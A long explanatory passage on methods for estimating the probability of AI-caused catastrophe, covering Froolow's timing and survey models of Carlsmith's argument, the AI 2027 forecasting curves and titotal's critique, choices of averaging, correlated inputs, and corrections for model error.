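Froolow, who has taught modelling in health economics, tested how much it matters that Carlsmith's model doesn't track when each step towards catastrophe happens. The model gives the probability that every step goes wrong, regardless of timing. But if researchers solved alignment in 2050, for example, they would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened in 2055.

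Froolow therefore had three outcomes compete to happen first:

- An AI system that people can't control causes a catastrophe, through the steps in Carlsmith's model.
- Researchers find a solution to alignment so complete that the risk from uncontrolled AI falls to zero.
- Something else ends the race, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe.

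The model runs this race thousands of times. The probability of each step stays fixed at the average answer from a survey of people interested in AI risk, so only the timing differs from an ordinary chain of probabilities. In each run, the model draws the time between steps at random from the survey answers and records which outcome comes first. It assumes that advanced AI arrives by 2070.

Without timing, the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI was 9.8%. With timing, it was 6.7%, a reduction of about a third.

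The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment arrive a few years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, and using random draws lets the model account for their answers.

Some of the probability of AI catastrophe moved to nuclear war, totalitarian rule and other disasters that happened first, so the reduction doesn't mean that humanity is a third safer.

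In Froolow's model, delaying AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Froolow calculated from this that each year of delay raises the probability of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, but doubted that the model was good enough to support that figure. Timing makes less difference if catastrophe would follow soon after AI arrives, because there is little time for anything else to happen first.

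The chance that alignment is solved before a catastrophe lowers the risk by an amount that depends on how correlated the two dates are. Suppose the dates for catastrophe and alignment are normally distributed around 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If they are independent, alignment comes first 41% of the time, which would reduce a 9.8% risk to 5.8%. But rapid progress in AI might bring both dates forward. With a correlation of 0.9, alignment comes first only 23% of the time and the risk is 7.6%. With a perfect correlation, alignment always comes five years after the catastrophe date and the risk stays at 9.8%.

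Treating alignment as a single event is another large assumption, and it could bias the result in either direction. If there is a 30% chance that researchers find a complete solution in time, the risk falls from 9.8% to 6.9%. If what they find only halves the danger, the risk is 8.3%. But partial solutions may be easier to find. If there is a further 40% chance of one that halves the danger, in addition to the 30% chance of a complete solution, the risk is 4.9%. Froolow briefly tried adding a test that would reveal misaligned systems before people gave them power, which moved a good deal more probability away from catastrophe, but left it out of the main result.

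The race ends when researchers find a complete solution, but developers would still have to use it. A developer in a hurry might ignore it if it were expensive or slowed the system down. The number of developers also matters, because if 19 out of 20 companies adopt the solution, the risk from the twentieth remains.

A more basic problem is that the survey answers may already account for the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. Someone asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe would naturally consider this. If respondents did, the 9.8% already includes the discount, and the model applies it twice. Froolow tried to avoid this by separating the chance that alignment is trivially easy from the chance that it is hard but achievable. It is difficult to know whether respondents kept the two apart.

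Froolow's model gives good reason to include timing in an estimate, but its 6.7% shouldn't replace Carlsmith's figure. Froolow presented the model as a demonstration and acknowledged that Carlsmith's simpler structure avoids some mistakes, such as assuming that time, rather than money or expertise, limits alignment research. The 6.7% is also conditional on AI arriving by 2070. Multiplying it by Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility gives 4.4%, and multiplying it by the superforecasters' 40% for AGI gives 2.7%, though neither the 65% nor the 40% refers to quite the same technology as the model.

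### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. Its forecasting model covers the early part of the scenario and estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The simpler version of the model extends a trend measured by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR times people on various tasks and finds the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. In the model, this "time horizon" starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set the model's threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks.

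If the doubling time stays the same, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They also gave about 40% to exponential growth. On the faster curve, the total time for n doublings, starting from a doubling time of T and with each one shorter by a fraction α, is:

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

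As n increases, the total time taken by n doublings approaches T / α and never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (T) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (α = 0.1), the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. This property is central to titotal's criticism of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

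The effect is easiest to see when the model starts with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach the two thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and none of the model's other adjustments.

| Curve and threshold | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, six weeks | 45 months | 206 months |
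| Exponential, ten years | 73 months | 234 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster, six weeks | 29 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster, ten years | 37 months | 45 months |

The far weaker starting point delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by 16 months or less on the faster curve. When a Reddit user made the same change in the full simulation, the median date moved out to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

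Some of the data still matter, because the 45-month limit is proportional to the doubling time. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would extend the limit to 70 months, and its faster figure for 2024 and 2025, 3.5 months, would shorten it to 35. But the limit depends just as much on the 10%, which the forecasters did not derive from data and originally treated as certain. At 5% the limit is 90 months, and at 15% it is 30.

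Titotal accepts that a formula that eventually reaches infinity can still be useful over a short period, but he found little evidence for this particular formula. The forecasters argued that a person who can do a one-week task needs relatively few new skills to do a one-year task. He replied that AI systems learn from examples, and that there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. The forecasters also cited the recent acceleration in METR's data, but the acceleration rests on few data points and could be a one-off improvement.

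METR's data can't settle the question by themselves. Titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points, each with three adjustable values, and they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some data points than to others:

| Assumption about growth | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
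|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s faster curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Titotal didn't endorse any of these or consider them equally likely. Mid-2026 has passed, and no developer has announced a system that meets the definition of a superhuman coder, which counts against the first row and against the second row's date for six weeks. The remaining dates range from the end of this year to never.

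### The reply and the later models

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to fix several of them. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that publishing a flawed model was better than publishing a date with no explanation, because others could find the flaws and build on the work. At first they said the criticism wouldn't move their median forecast much, but in a later edit they said it might.

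Other readers were divided over how good a model has to be before anyone should use it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a forecast should match past data, and judges that titotal was sometimes too strict. *The practical value of flawed models* is a response by someone who had already experimented with the code and set the probability of the faster curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. A practical advantage of a published model is that readers who reject an assumption can change it and see how the forecast date changes.

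The assumption about how much AI systems speed up AI research may matter as much as the choice of curve. The original model applies this speed-up to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" accelerates. Titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that the model implied AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. The forecasters preferred a version of the model that adds several steps before a superhuman coder exists. In that version, removing the speed-up moved Lifland's median by four years.

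*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives an independent example of the same effect. Its author estimates that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training a system that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. AI systems developed on the way to AGI help to close this gap, so including their work shortens the forecast.

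Lifland revised the model within a couple of months. He allowed the 10% to vary and moved his median in the preferred version to 2030, about two years later than before. Titotal welcomed letting the 10% vary but found the new treatment of the curve stranger than the old one, because growth now usually started exponential and switched to the faster curve at a random point.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, replaced these models. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the original model's, in significant part because it included a smaller speed-up to research before that point. This delay, eight months after the first publication, is comparable to the three-year gap between the exponential and faster curves at Lifland's threshold in the table above. METR's measurements limit the range of plausible forecasts,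 but the date still depended heavily on the forecasters' choices about acceleration and feedback.

Part of the public disagreement was about what "2027" meant. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. An analyst who used 2027 as the expected date would therefore be assuming a much earlier date than the team's own forecast.

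### How much the date moves the risk

A large disagreement about dates can produce a fairly small disagreement about risk. If the analyst in the worked example halves her probability of early arrival to 20% and raises late arrival to 60%, her overall estimate falls from 9.2% to 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.08 = 7.8%. If she instead moves the 20 points to no arrival before the deadline, it falls to 6.2%.

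The effect is larger when the risk varies more between paths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts, for example, the chance of mass death from AI by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people could accept both figures and still reach different overall estimates. If, for simplicity, these are the only possible paths, someone who gives rapid progress an 80% chance would estimate the risk at 8.4%, while someone who gives it a 20% chance would estimate 3.6%. They could argue about alignment without realizing that they disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

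## Ranges of values for uncertain inputs

Most of the calculations so far use a single value for each input. But an analyst who puts the chance of some step at 50% may be confident that it is close to 50%, or may think it is either very low or very high without knowing which. She can record the difference by replacing the single value with a probability distribution, which gives the input's possible values and how likely each one is.

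### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation carries these distributions through a model. A computer draws a random value from each input's distribution, runs the model with those values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the output, which shows the average risk and how often the risk exceeds any given level.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, as in Carlsmith's model, and an analyst thinks the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. She also assumes the six values are independent. There are only 64 combinations, so she can list them all instead of simulating.

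| Steps with a probability of 10% | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53% |
| One | 6 | 5.9% |
| Two | 15 | 0.66% |
| Three | 20 | 0.073% |
| Four | 15 | 0.0081% |
| Five | 6 | 0.0009% |
| Six | 1 | 0.0001% |

The mean of the 64 results is 1.6%, the same as she would get by putting every step at 50% and multiplying. Her uncertainty doesn't change the mean, because the mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means. The median is much lower, at about 0.07%. Only 7 of the 64 combinations give a risk above the mean, and those seven account for 89% of the mean.

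The results are lopsided because high and low values don't cancel out when multiplied. Lowering one step from 50% to 10% divides the risk by five, while raising it to 90% multiplies the risk by only 1.8. One low value is therefore enough to make the overall risk small, whatever the other five are.

With more inputs, or inputs that can take any value in a range, listing every combination becomes impractical, so the analyst has to simulate. In this example, 5,000 random draws would typically give a mean within about 0.1 percentage points of the true 1.6%. More draws would reduce that error, but not the error from a badly chosen range.

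### The Fermi paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used this kind of simulation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, where it makes a very large difference to the result. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilizations, yet nobody has seen any sign of them.

In the simplest example from Sandberg and colleagues, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random, the galaxy had no civilizations 21.45% of the time.

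The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, but the chance of an empty galaxy differs because the same unknown probability applies to every star. If that probability is extremely low, all 100 billion stars are likely to be empty.

Something similar could happen with AI if many developers each take a risk of the same unknown size. Suppose 20 developers each deploy one system, with a 10% chance of catastrophe per deployment. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 are safe is 12%. If the risk per deployment is instead equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and is the same for all 20, the average is still 10% but the chance that all are safe rises to 42%. The six-step model has no such repetition, since it gives the probability of a single catastrophe, and only the mean matters for a single event.

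Sandberg and colleagues assigned a distribution to each factor in the Drake equation, a standard formula for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. In one method, they collected published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them and repeated the process. The results had a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100, and 30% were below one. This method uses disagreement between researchers as a measure of how uncertain everyone should be.

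### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

Froolow adopted this method in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund. The fund, a grant-making body, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented, and described 3% as low enough to change its priorities.

Froolow surveyed readers of three online communities interested in AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that AGI is invented and by separating an out-of-control system from one that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

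| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
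| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer to a direct question about the overall risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents for each step. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

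The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds from 5,000 simulated risks, converted back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. The ordinary mean of the same simulated risks was about 9.7%.

Most of the drop in the estimate from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of averages, although Froolow presented it as the result of accounting for uncertainty. The percentages for each step in the table are also geometric means of odds, which are higher than ordinary means when most answers are high. For answers of 50%, 90% and 99%, for example, the ordinary mean is 79.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 90.6%. Froolow later multiplied the ordinary means for each step and got 9.74%. This calculation needs no simulation,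 and its result matches the simulated mean of 9.7% apart from random error and some missing answers.

Changing the average for the steps therefore lowered the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%, and changing the average for the final results lowered it further to 1.6%, while the simulation added the spread of results.

The spread is sensitive to a few extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. When only the self-described experts' answers were used, 35% to 40% of the results were below 3%, so the "more likely than not" claim doesn't hold for that group.

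Froolow entered the essay in Open Philanthropy's own contest under the name Alex Bates, and it later won a third prize of $25,000. Open Philanthropy noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which average to use

Several commenters objected that 1.6% is the wrong number to act on. One gave the example of a player who wins a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks these are equally likely. Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

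If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, she should take it, because she would gain an average of 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 per game if she played many times with a fresh second coin each time. Someone who used 9% as the chance of winning would expect to lose about $11 and would refuse. The mean is correct here because of the law of total probability.

The same law applies to Froolow's worlds. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5% to the overall risk. So the total can't be 1.6%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

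Froolow replied that the choice between averages was a side issue, because any single number hides the distribution. For example, a policy designed for a 10% risk might suit neither a world where the risk is 1% nor one where it is 50%. Froolow had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and thought the right choice depended on whether the simulated results were forecasts or possible outcomes.

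The distinction is useful, but it counts against the 1.6% figure. Froolow describes the results as worlds we might live in, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the mean of its probabilities in those worlds. The trousers example shows that people may need to prepare for more than one case, but not that someone who has to act before knowing which case is real should use a lower probability.

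The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are forecasts from people who each know something different. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with access to private information gives it 0.1%. The ordinary mean is about 5%, and would still be about 5% if the insider said 0.01%, so it barely reflects how sure the insider is. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

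It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery should double every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds double too, which isn't generally true of the ordinary mean.

On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.122 for the ordinary mean. This is some evidence that the geometric mean works in practice, but the advantage is small. The questions had known outcomes and many active forecasters, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to existential risk.

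*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the ordinary mean of probabilities even for some disagreements between experts. For example, a reader who knows nothing about the subject may be unable to tell whether to trust an expert who says 1% or another who says 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2%.

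The better choice depends on why the experts differ. If the reader thinks one expert has the right model and the other is mistaken, 5.5% is the better choice, because she is averaging over two possible worlds. If she thinks each has evidence the other lacks, 3.2% is more reasonable. In debates about AI risk, both explanations are probably true to some extent, and nobody has a good way to measure how much each contributes.

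The geometric mean also gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. A single answer of 0% would pull the average to zero, and an answer of 100% has no finite odds. Froolow therefore changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, which meant that an answer of 99.9% was treated as more confident than an answer of 100%.

### When the values move together

Even when the ordinary mean is used, the estimate depends on whether the inputs are independent. In the worked example, suppose the six values always move together, so that either every step has a probability of 10% or every step has a probability of 90%. The risk is then either 0.0001% or 53%, and the mean is 27%, about 17 times higher than when the values are independent, even though the analyst's uncertainty about each step is the same.

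Even a modest suspicion that the values move together raises her estimate substantially. If she has 20% credence that they do and 80% that they are independent, her estimate is 0.20 × 27% + 0.80 × 1.6% = 6.7%, more than four times what it would be if she were certain they were independent.

As with Carlsmith's premises, multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer only if the forecaster updates at each step on the earlier steps having happened. When the values move together, the first step has a 50% chance, the second 82%, the third 89% and the other three about 90% each, so the chance that all six happen is 27%. A forecaster who answered 50% at every step would get 1.6%.

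Froolow's simulation removes any correlation between the steps because it can take each step's answer from a different person. If Ada gave 10% for every step and Ben gave 90%, most of the simulated results would mix their answers in combinations that neither of them believes.

A commenter suggested checking this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. Froolow did so using the original answers, some of which were missing.

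| How the answers were combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random respondent | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary mean by nearly 80%. Froolow accepted that correlated answers could distort the method's results, but thought an error of this size tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. This is a fair defence of the distribution's general shape, but it is less help to someone choosing between estimates of 10% and 17%.

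The correlation may reflect a real connection that respondents noticed between the steps, such as a careless industry that makes every failure more likely. In that case, an estimate should keep the correlation. Or some respondents may be pessimistic or optimistic about every question regardless of the evidence, and mixing their answers would remove a bias. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Sandberg and colleagues also treated their factors as independent. They were able to test two physical processes that might link the factors and found a modest effect, but nobody can do an equivalent test for AI.

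The survey gives another reason to doubt the 1.6%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the geometric mean of their odds was 23.2%. When each respondent's six answers were multiplied together, the same average was 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of this tenfold gap, but the rest suggests that many respondents did not believe the figure their six answers implied. Froolow considered the multiplied figure more reliable, arguing that people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads, but the multiple-stage fallacy is a reason to doubt that figure.

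### What the spread is for

A second-order distribution is a distribution over what a probability should be. A single bet depends only on the mean of this distribution, so an analyst who must decide without learning more needs only the mean. The spread becomes useful when she can investigate before deciding.

The analyst who treats nanotechnology as a prerequisite estimates the risk at 3% if the chance that an AI system could build it is 10%, and at 15% if that chance is 50%. If she finds the two chances equally likely, her mean estimate is 9%.

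Suppose an analyst thinks one input to her risk estimate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, which would make the risk of catastrophe 3% or 15%. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a policy that would certainly prevent it costs 5. Without the policy her expected loss is 9 units, so she should adopt it. Now suppose a study could tell her which value of the input is right. If it were 10%, she would drop the policy and accept an expected loss of 3. If it were 50%, she would keep the policy and pay 5. Her average loss would be 4 instead of 5, so the study is worth up to 1 unit to her. A colleague who was sure that the risk was 9% would also adopt the policy but would have no reason to pay for the study.

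The study's value also depends on the model's structure. In her other version, where a catastrophe could also happen without nanotechnology, the two possible risks are 25.5% and 27.5%. She would adopt the policy in either case, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

The spread also indicates how unstable an estimate is. The analyst should expect the study to move her estimate up or down by six percentage points in the first version and by one in the second. She can't predict the direction, because if she expected the study to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. Readers learn far more from "9%, and a study of nanotechnology would move it to 3% or 15%" than from 9% alone.

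The analyst has to say what a distribution over levels of risk is about, because she can split the same overall probability in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%. It could also be a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. At the extreme, it is a 90% chance of a world where the catastrophe won't happen and a 10% chance of one where it will. In that sense, we "probably live in a zero-risk world" whenever the overall risk is below 50%, but splitting the risk this way doesn't reduce it.

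One weakness of Froolow's claim that the risk is probably under 3% is that the simulated worlds differ in whose answer is right for each step, which no experiment would reveal directly. Froolow's analogy in the comments is clearer because it involves a homeowner who can find out who wired her house. She hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of fire each year, then learns from a builder that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and the others 1%.

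It also matters whether people can change the input that separates the high-risk case from the low-risk one. They can't change whether chemistry allows nanofactories, so they can only find out and prepare. But what people do now helps determine whether governments will regulate AI developers competently, so waiting to learn the answer could be a mistake.

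## Allowing for a model that is wrong or incomplete

Drawing each input from a range of values accounts for doubt about the inputs, but not for doubt about the model itself. If a model has six steps and they are the wrong ones, better values for them won't correct the estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that people who study catastrophic AI risk disagree about both the scenarios and the numbers, and that most of them handle this by describing several scenarios without giving each a probability. To include doubt about the model in an estimate, an analyst has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it were.

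### The correction for model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that its writers made a serious mistake is probably much higher than one in a billion. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the law of total probability gives:

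P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, the overall probability of catastrophe, P(X), is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The correction works the same way for an AI model with a less extreme result. Suppose the model gives 0.2%, there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, and the risk would be 10% if it were:

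0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 10% = 0.18% + 1% ≈ 1.2%

About 85% of this total comes from the analyst's two guesses about the model, and the other 15% from the model itself. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's premises also gives 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Roughly the same amount of doubt about the model would explain the gap, though nobody knows whether they reasoned this way.

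Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed too. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the report's. They also consider the objection that their correction would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops the pencil. This reply doesn't work for advanced AI, because people have proposed several mechanisms by which it could cause a catastrophe.

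### How often arguments fail

Retractions give a rough lower limit for the chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never attract enough attention to be retracted.

For a closer estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are accurate enough for the question and the calculations are correct:

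P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations)

The physicist Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactive decay, which heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are also common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying.

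For Carlsmith's argument, the theory would include the claim that capable AI systems with the wrong goals tend to seek power, and the model would be his six premises. Someone might give the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 60% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 95% chance. The whole argument would then have a 46% chance of being sound, although each part looked fairly reliable.

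A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year of operation. The study took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an error after the accelerator had run for five years. The study had treated the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, but anyone able to do the study must live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

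Extremely low risk estimates are hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The paper argues that such a number is not very informative, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much larger.

### Whether doubt always raises the estimate

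Critics of low estimates sometimes claim that doubt about a model's structure can only increase the risk. The correction shows when that is true. Rearranging it gives the change in the estimate:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × (P(X | not A) − P(X | A))

Doubt therefore moves the estimate towards the risk that would apply if the model were wrong. The table sets that risk at 10%.

| Model's figure | Estimate with a 10% chance that the model is wrong | Estimate with a 50% chance that it is wrong |
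|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can raise a risk estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is. A 50% estimate then falls to 46%, while a 10% estimate stays the same however much anyone doubts the model. Ord and colleagues also note that doubt lowers very high estimates. It raised the estimates in their examples only because they had chosen catastrophes that scientists considered extremely unlikely.

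How much an estimate changes when it allows for model error depends on the risk assigned to the case where the model is wrong. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers the possibility that objective moral truths exist and would restrain a superintelligent system. The risk in that case would be roughly zero. If this were the only way for a 50% estimate to be wrong, giving it a 10% chance of being true would lower the estimate to about 45%. The estimate would fall to roughly zero only if the analyst were certain of the objection.

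The risk if the model is wrong is very hard to estimate, because the analyst usually doesn't know how it would be wrong. If she used 50% because she had no idea, the overall estimate would rise from 0.2% to 5.2%, almost entirely because of that choice. She could use a survey of AI researchers instead, but some of them may have relied on the same argument she is assuming is wrong.

A forecaster who knows what kind of thing a model leaves out can say more definitely how it would change the estimate. Suppose the model's listed routes to catastrophe give a risk of 6.2%, and there is a 3% chance of catastrophe by some other route if all of those fail. Including the other route raises the total to 9.0%, and adding an omitted route never lowers the total. Adding an omitted protection cannot raise it, and Froolow's timing model, which added one, lowered the estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%.

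*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) proposes calculating the risk in two ways. A list of ways AI could destroy humanity gives a lower limit on the risk, and a list of ways humanity could survive gives an upper limit, because either list may be incomplete. If the lower limit is higher than the upper limit, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful, but it requires both models to cover the same outcome over the same period, and Carlsmith's model and the survival stories do not.

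### Averaging over competing models

An analyst who can describe the alternatives can calculate the risk under each and take a weighted average:

P(X) = w₁ × P(X | M₁) + w₂ × P(X | M₂) + …

Each weight w is her credence that the model M is the right one, and the weights add up to 100%. The 5.1% in the worked example of routes to takeover was such an average, with 25% weight on a model in which nanotechnology is necessary and 75% on one in which any route is enough.

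Statisticians can often use data to adjust the weights. They multiply each model's starting weight by the probability it gave to what later happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to 100%. If two models start with equal weights and one gave 80% to an event that occurred while the other gave 20%, the weights become 80% and 20%. This works poorly for AI takeover. A model in which takeover requires nanotechnology and one in which it doesn't can both give a high probability to each year passing without a takeover, so those years hardly change the weights.

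Overlapping models cause another problem. Suppose she has four models. Three are versions of Carlsmith's chain and give 1%, 2% and 3%. The fourth assumes that survival needs several things to go right, and gives 40%. With equal weights, the average is 11.5%, and adding another version of the chain with a similarly low estimate would reduce it further, even if nothing new had been learned about AI. If she instead gives the chain approach half the weight, split equally among its three versions because they share most of their assumptions, the average is 21%.

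The formula also assumes that one of the models is right. Ord and colleagues point out that risk assessors often have several models and know that all of them are incomplete. Averaging the models won't reveal an omission they share. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after rubber seals failed on a cold morning. The analysis before the launch gave too little attention to how the seals would behave at temperatures outside the range of the existing data. Working more carefully within the same kind of model, or averaging ten such models, would not have corrected this.

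A conclusion is more secure when independent arguments support it. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used two such arguments. Physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about AI risk tend to share assumptions about how AI systems acquire goals and what intelligence can achieve, so a second argument usually removes much less doubt.

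### An interactive version of Carlsmith's model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the project that produced the MTAIR map, presents a version of Carlsmith's model that runs in a web browser. Users enter their own probabilities for the six premises and can compare the result with those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median is 9.15%, but their figures vary widely, and some were reluctant to accept his way of dividing up the problem.

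The model also turns the reviewers' disagreement into a second-order distribution. For each premise, it fits a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, so every value lies between 0% and 100%. It then draws a value from each of the six distributions and multiplies them. In one graph, about 10% of experts put the risk above 17% and about 5% put it above 27%. In another, half put it below 1% and 10% put it above 15%.

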